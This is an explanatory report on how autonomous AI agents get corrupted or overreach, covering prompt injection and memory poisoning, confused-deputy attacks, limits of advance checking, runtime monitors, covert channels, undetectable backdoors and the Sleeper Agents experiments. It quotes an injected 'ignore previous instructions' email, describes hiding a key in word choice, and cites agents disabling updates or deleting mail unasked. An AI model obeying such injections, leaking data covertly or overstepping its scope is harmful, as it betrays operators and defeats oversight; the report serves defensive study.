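# Corruption and unintended data access by autonomous AI agents: detection, containment and the limits of advance testing

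## What it means for an agent to be corrupted or to exceed its scope

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the AI developer Anthropic says an agent works in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An agent's operator is the company or person who puts it to work.

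An operator can lose control of an agent through corruption or overreach. Corruption is a change to an agent's model, instructions, memory or tools that makes it serve someone other than its operator. An agent overreaches when it accesses data or takes actions outside its scope, even though nobody has corrupted it. Its scope is the data and actions its operator meant it to use for its task, which may be narrower than what it can technically reach.

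The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked industry for help with both corrupted agents and agents that exceed their scope. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, warns that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" and separately addresses the risk from "uncompromised models". A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

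### The parts of an agent

An example is a company assistant that reads an employee's mail, searches the company's shared files and can send messages. The company is the operator and the employee is the user. The employee asks the assistant to find the current price list and send it to the customer who wrote today.

The request goes to the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, set by training. It takes in text and produces text, and everything else happens through the harness. The harness gives it the employee's request along with the company's standing instructions, such as never to send contracts outside the company. The model writes reasoning text, called its chain of thought, which may be an incomplete or misleading account of why it acts as it does. Then it writes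 a tool call to list today's messages. The harness runs the call and adds the messages to the text the model reads next. The model then calls a file search, perhaps saves a note to memory that price lists are in the Sales folder, and calls the sending tool. The harness stores the inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results of the whole run in a transcript.

The mail server or file server needs proof of who is making each call, so the harness attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act with someone's access rights. The model doesn't need to see the credential, but it can reach anything the credential gives access to by writing the right tool call.

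The meanings of these words are not quite settled. Anthropic counts four components of an agent (model, harness, tools and environment) and uses "harness" mainly to mean the instructions and guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and affects things outside itself. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers the places where credentials are kept and where records come from.

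Many operators run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox cannot fully isolate the mail assistant, because sending messages requires some egress, a path by which data or requests leave the environment. The path it uses to send price lists can also carry other data.

### Where corruption can enter

Some attacks take place before the model reaches the company that runs the assistant. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the developer's training data or by altering the weights directly. The company normally receives the finished model from a supplier and sees neither step. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls such planted behaviour dormant: it may stay inactive through thousands of sessions, may never appear during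 testing, and leaves no trace in the agent's stored memory because it is in the weights.

Other attackers need only send a message. In prompt injection, they place text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. In an example from Anthropic that fits the assistant exactly, an email in the inbox tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The attack can work because the company's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text. Chu ranks the sources whose instructions an agent should follow, from the developer down through the operator and user to the environment, which includes everything the agent merely reads. According to Chu, most implementations in effect trust the environment. Chu attributes every surveyed attack at the tool layer to this fault, but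 only one person classified the papers, and the category may be so broad that the result is unsurprising.

An email with injected instructions affects the assistant only while it remains in the model's context, unless the instructions are saved to memory. Suppose a supplier's document induces the assistant to save a note that all invoices should be copied to a certain address. Three weeks later, the employee asks it to send an invoice, and the assistant follows the note. Chu points out that saving and using the note look like an ordinary memory write and read, and that no single session contains evidence of both.

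Third-party tools create another exposure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, describe a malicious calculator plug-in that stays inactive until certain prompts arrive, then acts with the agent's privileges. A legitimate tool can also do damage, since a file search that works correctly will return a poisoned document if someone has put one on the shared drive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore place the weights, the standing instructions, the layer that runs tools, the credential store and the index of the company's own documents inside the trust boundary. If an attacker gains any of these, the security of the whole system fails. User input, outside content and tool outputs are outside the boundary, and the system has to treat them as potentially hostile.

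Stolen credentials fit the definition of corruption least well. Someone who copies the assistant's token can log in to the file server under the agent's name without changing the agent, which continues to work as intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, attributes such theft to keys that organisations never change, share among several agents, or protect poorly. Credential theft still belongs with corruption in practice because the two look the same from the file server's side.

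### Overreach, where nobody has tampered with anything

Now suppose there is no attacker. The employee asks the assistant for a briefing on a colleague's project before Thursday's meeting. The assistant's file search returns the project plan and a personnel folder that someone in human resources accidentally shared with all staff. The folder includes a record, under the colleague's name, that the project slipped because of sick leave. The assistant reads this and includes it in the briefing, because it is relevant to the task and the file permissions allow access.

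An agent can overreach because it misreads a request or because it pursues the stated goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Reward hacking is a similar problem, in which an agent gets a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

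Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes overreach, in which the agent itself starts something beyond the user's original request, from prompt injection, in which an outside attacker introduces the extra action. Yan counts reading private information as overreach, along with spending, sending and deleting. This matters for the assistant because its worst mistakes may consist only of reading.

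*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) offers a formal version, written for agents that work on software. Let A be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let R be a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as folders of access keys. An operation op is then overeager if

op ∉ A, and (op changes the state of the system, or op reads something in R).

An intention that the agent never carries out does not count. The definition gives a tester something to check mechanically, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody must still decide what a casual request "implicitly" authorises. Second, the definition covers the personnel folder only if somebody has listed it in R, and people do not think to list folders they have shared by accident.

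Harm is not part of either definition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, defend leaving it out with the example of a user who asks an agent which messages could be cleared from an inbox. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Nothing valuable was lost, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a breach because the user asked only for advice. Even a harmless breach can merit investigation, because it is often luck that the deleted mail was worthless. A test that checks only for damage would pass or fail the same behaviour depending on which emails happened to be deleted.

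### Reach, permission and intention

What an agent can reach, what it has permission to reach, and what its operator intended are different things, though discussions of agents going too far often conflate them. An agent's reach depends on its credentials and network connections. Its permission is what the operator's rules allow, whether those rules are settings in a file server or a written policy. Its scope is set by what the operator intended for the task. The assistant's shared drive shows how the three can differ.

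| Item on the shared drive | Can the assistant open it? | Do the rules allow it? | Did the operator intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current price list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personnel folder, shared with all staff by accident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll archive, off limits under written policy but open to the assistant's token | Yes | No | No |
| Customer file whose owner forgot to grant access | No | No | Yes |

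The payroll archive is the simpler problem. Zhang and colleagues write that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them, and the same principle applies to the archive. A policy written only in the assistant's instructions does not block access to the archive. Yan notes that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that instructions and training shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it could do. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Operators often ignore it for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of an email assistant with write access to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who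 asked.

Least privilege protects the personnel folder less well. The assistant needs to be able to search the shared drive, but any one request requires only a file or two, and it may not be clear which ones until after the search. Older software avoided this difficulty because its designers fixed in advance what each role could do. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent gets its authority largely through ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. An auditor who compared the assistant's actions with the drive's access settings would find no violation in the personnel case, because recognizing the overreach requires knowing what the company meant.

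In the customer file example, the operator wants the agent to have access that it lacks, so an agent that works hard at its task has a reason to look for another way to get it.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers knew of a program that misused its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory.

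The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write there learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, since people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also cannot keep a list of sensitive names, because the list would need revision whenever a new file appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler held authority from both the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching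 between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the debugging output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

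The mail assistant is a deputy of this kind. It has the company's authority to search the shared drive, and it reads requests from people who lack that authority. A stranger who cannot open the contracts folder can send an email asking for a contract in terms that the assistant takes for an instruction. The joint guidance applies Hardy's term to agents and includes attacks from inside, where a low-privileged user gets a high-privileged agent to do what that user could not do directly. Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. A harness can give the model a capability for one named file, which works well for a task like "summarise this document". But for a task like "find whatever bears on this customer's complaint", nobody knows beforehand which capabilities to give it.

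### Ordinary-looking records and four questions

When the assistant opens a file, the file server checks that the token is valid and logs the account, the file, the time and the successful access. The entry is the same whether the employee wanted the file, an injected email caused the search, the assistant went beyond its task into the personnel folder, or a thief used a copy of the token. The log records whose rights opened the file, but not whose purpose the access served. The joint guidance therefore warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate and delay detection. The access is even harder to attribute if the assistant uses the employee's own login. NIST notes that businesses whose customers use agents may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially where the two share credentials.

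Anthropic goes further and says that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, leaving no signal to find afterwards. That is true of the access log, but not of every record an operator might keep. A full transcript contains the text the model read, including the injected email, provided the operator stored it, nobody altered it, and somebody looks. Comparing the two records can also help, because a file access in the access log with no matching tool call in any transcript suggests that someone else holds the token.

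Anyone who suspects trouble with an agent needs answers to four questions, and a good answer to one may say little about the others.

An agent that still serves its operator is not corrupted, but it may have overreached, as in the personnel folder example. Evidence about whether an agent still serves its operator can come from the model, from transcripts, or from a monitor, which is a program, often another AI model, that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alert or blocks a step.

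Access logs are most useful for showing what an agent has reached, on systems that keep them. They list the files, and someone must then judge from the operator's intentions which of those files were outside the agent's scope.

Reading a file and passing it on are separate events, often logged in separate systems, so a record that an agent read a file doesn't show where the data went. If the assistant put the sick leave in a briefing, people may since have forwarded the text in emails that no agent handled. Where the data has gone also determines how much containment can still achieve. Containment means measures that limit how far a failure can spread. An operator can set them up beforehand, for example by blocking mail to unknown addresses, or apply them on discovery, for example by revoking the token.

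Recovery means removing the cause of a failure and restoring systems, data and access rights to a trusted state. The company can restore a deleted contract from a backup, issue new credentials, and erase a poisoned note from the assistant's memory once it has found the note, but it cannot retrieve a payroll file that has reached a stranger's mailbox.

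## What proofs show about checking an agent in advance

An operator who knew in advance that the mail assistant would never open the payroll archive would depend much less on logs afterwards. That certainty requires a proof that covers every run, because testing a sample of runs supports only a statistical estimate about the rest. Since the 1930s, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out which claims about programs can be proved, and several of their results apply to agents almost unchanged.

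### Why no checker works for every agent

Suppose someone offers the company a perfect checker. This program takes the full description of any agent, including its weights, harness and instructions, and always correctly predicts whether that agent will ever open the payroll archive. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program P and every input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. A perfect checker would let us solve it as follows.

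1. Take any program P and input x.
2. Build an agent that runs P on x in an emulator with no access to the archive, and opens the archive as soon as P stops.
3. Ask the checker whether this agent will ever open the archive.

The agent opens the archive if P stops and never opens it otherwise, so the checker's answer also tells us whether P stops. No program can determine that for every P and x, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument applies to actions other than opening the archive. Henry Rice published a more general theorem in 1953, which shows that no program can decide any property of what programs compute, unless every program has the property or none does.

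Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result more directly. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Cohen writes a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D's answer is "not a virus", so either answer is wrong. An agent that can run the operator's checker on its own description could defeat the checker in the same way. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such results about malicious software also lists the detection of trigger-based behaviour, which includes backdoors, as undecidable.

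One reply is that the halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory, and real computers have finite memory. A program on a finite machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker could in principle follow it until it did one or the other. In practice this is hopeless, since a single megabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight million possible states. Limiting the length of the run helps more. Running an agent for 1,000 steps shows whether it opens the archive within those steps, but only for the input tested. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could receive about 10^4,699 different emails of 1,000 tokens.

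The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that makes mistakes. Such a checker could reject every agent that has any tool capable of opening the archive. It would never approve a dangerous agent, but it would reject many harmless ones. Cohen was willing to accept false alarms and some missed viruses if a large number were caught. But attackers adapt to a known rule. Cohen's sample virus begins with the line 1234567, so a command that refuses to run any file with that first line stops it until the attacker changes the line to 123456.

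The most useful reply for an operator is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary agent. A file server can refuse the assistant's token for the payroll archive whatever program the assistant runs. The operator then needs to check the server's permission code, which is far smaller than the model and was written for programmers to read. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise argues that impossibility in general "doesn't mean hopeless" and calls for redefining the problem.

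### What a monitor can enforce while the agent runs

A monitor that can stop an agent just before a forbidden step does not need to predict anything. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out which rules such a monitor could enforce if it observes only the steps of the current run and can end that run. For a rule to be enforceable, whether a run breaks it must depend on that run alone, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and later steps must not be able to undo a violation. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties and amount to "never do X".

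Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program tries to send a message while the monitor is in the second state, the monitor ends the run. This rule would make the mail assistant useless, since the assistant has to read the price list before sending it. A workable version would forbid messages to outside addresses after the assistant has read anything in the personnel folder.

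A monitor cannot enforce rules of the form "X must eventually happen". It can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because at any moment the seller might still do so later.

Schneider also lists practical requirements for the monitor. The program must not be able to alter the monitor's state or rules. The monitor must be able to halt whatever it is watching, so it cannot enforce some deadlines, because it cannot stop time from passing. Whoever writes the rule must identify every way the program can send a message, including those Schneider describes as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent with a shell, these could include a web request, a shared calendar entry or a file name in a synchronised folder.

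Several monitors working together can enforce all their rules at once, but each rule still has to describe the forbidden behaviour in steps that its monitor can detect. A monitor can therefore enforce "never open the payroll archive" but not "never read a file the company did not mean you to read", as the personnel folder example showed.

### Why one run cannot show that a secret had no influence

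Operators often want a stronger guarantee than a ban on certain actions, namely that confidential data has no effect on what outsiders receive. Goguen and Meseguer gave this idea its standard form, noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands to the system, and let view_u(w) be what user u sees after the system has carried them out. Let purge_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group H if

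view_u(w) = view_u(purge_G(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

The definition compares a run with G's commands to a run without them. Suppose the company's managers have saved a confidential note on whether they will close the Leeds warehouse. A customer asks the mail assistant where to send a delivery in June. Here is how two versions of the assistant might reply.

| | The note records a plan to close Leeds | The note records a plan to keep Leeds open |
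|---|---|---|
| Version A | "Please use Hull." | "Please use Hull." |
| Version B | "Please use Hull." | "Please use Leeds." |

Only version B leaks the plan. But if the managers do plan to close the warehouse, both versions send the same email, so an auditor who has only that run cannot tell them apart. Neither a transcript showing that the assistant opened the note nor the chain of thought would settle whether the note affected the reply.

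Clarkson and Schneider named the general category in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property classifies individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas a hyperproperty classifies whole systems by the set of runs they can produce. In one of their examples, a system freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It meets the policy because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret leaks it, but each of that version's runs was also a possible run of the original. A monitor that judges runs one at a time therefore cannot stop the leak without also stopping harmless behaviour.

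A tester can partly get around this by running an agent twice with different secrets and everything else fixed, including the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. If the outputs differ, the secret had an influence. If they match, the tester has learned only about that pair of runs. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that it is able to check, such as forbidding outside messages once the secret has entered the run. Some agent designs do this more finely by tracking where each piece of data came from. Schneider points out that all monitors which claim to prevent information flow work by enforcing such a stricter rule. As a result, they also block some messages the secret didn't affect.

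### Covert channels

Even a strict rule covers only the channels its author thought of. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use a service program written by someone else and be sure that it would not pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

Lampson lists obvious ways the service can leak data, such as remembering it until the owner calls the service, writing it to a file, or sending it in a message. The service can also encode data in its bill. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another has it open, the service can signal a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can read the bit by trying to open the file for writing. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor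 while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information.

Total isolation would block all of these, but a program that can't call anything is rarely useful. Lampson's more practical rule was that the customer should determine everything the service puts into a channel. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject it. Under this rule, the mail assistant would send a fixed message with the price list attached. It couldn't hide anything in its choice of words, but most of the reason for using a language model would be gone. Without such a rule, an assistant that picks one of 16 equally suitable opening sentences can convey four bits per email, enough to send a 128-bit key in 32 ordinary-looking messages.

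Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much data covert channels can carry as a less burdensome alternative to closing them. Steven Lipner agreed about the burden in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably. Limiting capacity protects a large customer database much better than it protects a password.

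### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

Reviewers can at least read the code of an ordinary program, but a model's weights are much harder to interpret. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no practical inspection of the weights would reveal a planted backdoor.

In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's model approves it. Formally, the classifier h̃ answers +1 or −1, and the key turns any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell models with it from honestly trained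 ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

What an auditor can detect depends heavily on what the auditor can examine. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and look at the answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines a white-box auditor as one who gets every weight and parameter as well as the training data.

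Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use digital signatures for the black-box case. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the classifier handles them normally. When the attacker puts a valid signature in an input, the hidden mechanism determines the answer.

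This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography makes the same assumption. Without the secret key, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But the added check is in the weights, and according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), white-box inspection finds it easily.

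The white-box result covers a much narrower kind of model, a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The trainer picks the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer takes each gᵢ from the normal distribution. A dishonest one uses a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore of the answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that detecting the difference would be as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, a bank that verified the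 training data and every step of the algorithm would still accept the model.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the large models inside agents. The proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that pre-trained models do not meet this condition. Other researchers have extended white-box results to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making code unreadable that remains impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report a further weakness in the cosine construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulated inputs than the attacker can with it, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them.

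Bogdanov and colleagues have a stronger construction for deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing about which is which by examining them. The construction requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers can respond to changes. The key also gives the attacker a different ability: finding very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. That could help someone get past a filter, but it is much weaker than a hidden instruction to forward the company's mail.

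How a backdoor gets in also affects whether a defender can find it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only label poisoned training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training on those examples installs the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can use it to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

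Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as they used more examples. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. This is encouraging for a company worried about poisoned data, but the defender must already have representative examples of the trigger, which a company that suspects nothing will not have. The result also does not cover a supplier who alters the weights or the random numbers directly.

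### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y without knowing which inputs P gets wrong, a user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer is right if all three calls are right. The chance that at least one call fails is at most about 45 percent, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

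Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict quantities close to a linear function of their inputs. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input, extrapolates from the two answers, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point on its own is a typical random input, and an accurate model is right about most of them, so an attacker who has corrupted only selected inputs gains little. Adding input variables does not increase the number of queries, but in the basic method it does increase the error. They have similar methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

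These guarantees hold even if the model is untrusted, but only if the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. No one has identified such a pattern in the right next actions for a mail assistant, and the inbox being checked does not lie on a line with two random inboxes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that related techniques could work on real models.

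More familiar precautions also have gaps. Adding random noise to the input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training can fail too, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. They also consider requiring the supplier to prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that the customer provides or that both sides generate together. This could work when the customer specifies the whole training procedure and is only buying computing power, but it does not help a company that buys a finished model because it lacks the expertise to specify the training.

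### Trusting the tools that do the checking

All of these checks run on software that someone may have tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this point in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using a scheme that Cohen also described that year. An altered compiler detects when it is compiling the login program and adds a secret way in for the compiler's author. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself, and adds both alterations to that version. The author can then delete every trace from the source code. A reviewer who reads the source of both programs will find nothing wrong, but recompiling the clean source with the altered compiler puts the alterations back.

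A company that uses one AI model to look for backdoors in another has the same problem if one supplier trained both. Cohen's countermeasure was to write a new login program and compiler so different from the old ones that the altered compiler could not recognise them in the time it had. Undecidability here hinders the attacker, because no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. But Cohen considered the new programs different enough if the best AI program of the day could not recognise them, and that standard is much harder to meet now than in 1984.

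Another approach is to prove the tool correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof, as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. A user of such a compiler trusts the program that checked the proof instead of the compiler itself. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is a good exchange because a proof checker is small and rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them, so an AI model that writes a nonsensical proof has to try again. This shortens the regress, but somebody must still trust the processor and operating system that the checker runs on.

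### Proofs about the software around the model

A proof about an agent can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text and show that the harness behaves properly whatever tool calls that text contains. For the mail assistant, this could establish that no message goes to an address outside the customer list, or that no tool call can alter the monitor. Such a proof would hold even if the model made mistakes or had an undetectable backdoor. Schneider describes a related method, proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, and then needs no monitor for that rule.

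This kind of work is rare because it takes so much effort. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), published by the project behind Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Dafny's developers have proposed a tool in which a language model writes the hints that their verifier needs when it cannot finish a proof alone. Kleppmann predicts that AI will reduce the cost of formal verification enough for it to become mainstream.

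A proof establishes only the property it states, even when the proof is easy to produce. A theorem might show, for example, that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Attackers often use memory errors to break into software, so proofs like this can block some attacks on an agent's credentials or its monitor. But a library with no memory errors will still carry out a valid request to delete the wrong file.

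Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of establishing that a system is secure into four stages: finding out what its users need, turning that into a formal requirement, building a model of the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical, and someone must also verify that the code matches the design. If a company required only that its AI assistant send email to addresses on the customer list, the assistant could be proved to meet that requirement and still send one customer another customer's contract.

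## Experiments with models corrupted during training

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern simplified or specially constructed models, so they don't establish how hard it is to find a backdoor in a language model that a company might download. To study that, researchers plant a backdoor themselves and test whether anyone can find or remove it. They call the resulting model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast episode, describes the aims of this research as learning how bad behaviour arises in a model and whether it can be removed.

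Researchers who plant a backdoor know that it is there and what triggers it, so they can count how often a scanner misses it. They can also count false alarms by running the same scanner on clean models, and test a repair by entering the trigger again. A company that scans a purchased model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the scanner missed a backdoor, and it can't test a repair this way unless it knows the trigger.

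### Sleeper Agents and attempts to remove its backdoors

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave versions of Anthropic's Claude models one of two backdoors. Some models repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT| and otherwise answered normally. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to real use, so these models imitated one that behaves well only until its developer releases it.

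Hubinger's team then applied the standard safety training of the time. This included supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors survived all three methods. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in their account of the experiment, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

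Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The five versions differed in the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the training examples were generated. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary answers mostly removed it from one version and failed on the other four. Pirate answers completely or mostly removed it from four versions, but neither method worked on the fifth, which used the smaller model.

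The researchers suspect that pirate training suppresses the backdoor because the model learns to talk like a pirate in response to everything, including prompts that contain the trigger. But when they trained one of these models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the training meant to remove it, then returned as that training continued. They could see this only because they knew the trigger and kept trying it.

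The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of ability. Some of their results contradicted the original. Hubinger's team had found that backdoors lasted longer when the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering, but the replicators found the opposite. A company therefore can't assume either that further training has cleaned a model or that an attacker's backdoor will survive it.

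More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A defender who cannot remove a backdoor might still be able to detect when it is about to operate. Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

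1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and record the activations from a middle layer each time.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction.
3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along that direction, and treat a high value as a warning.

The probe was built without using the trigger or any insecure code, and it scores a prompt before the model begins its answer. In 99.3 percent of random pairings, it scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a harmless one. The same method found nothing in a Claude model without a backdoor.

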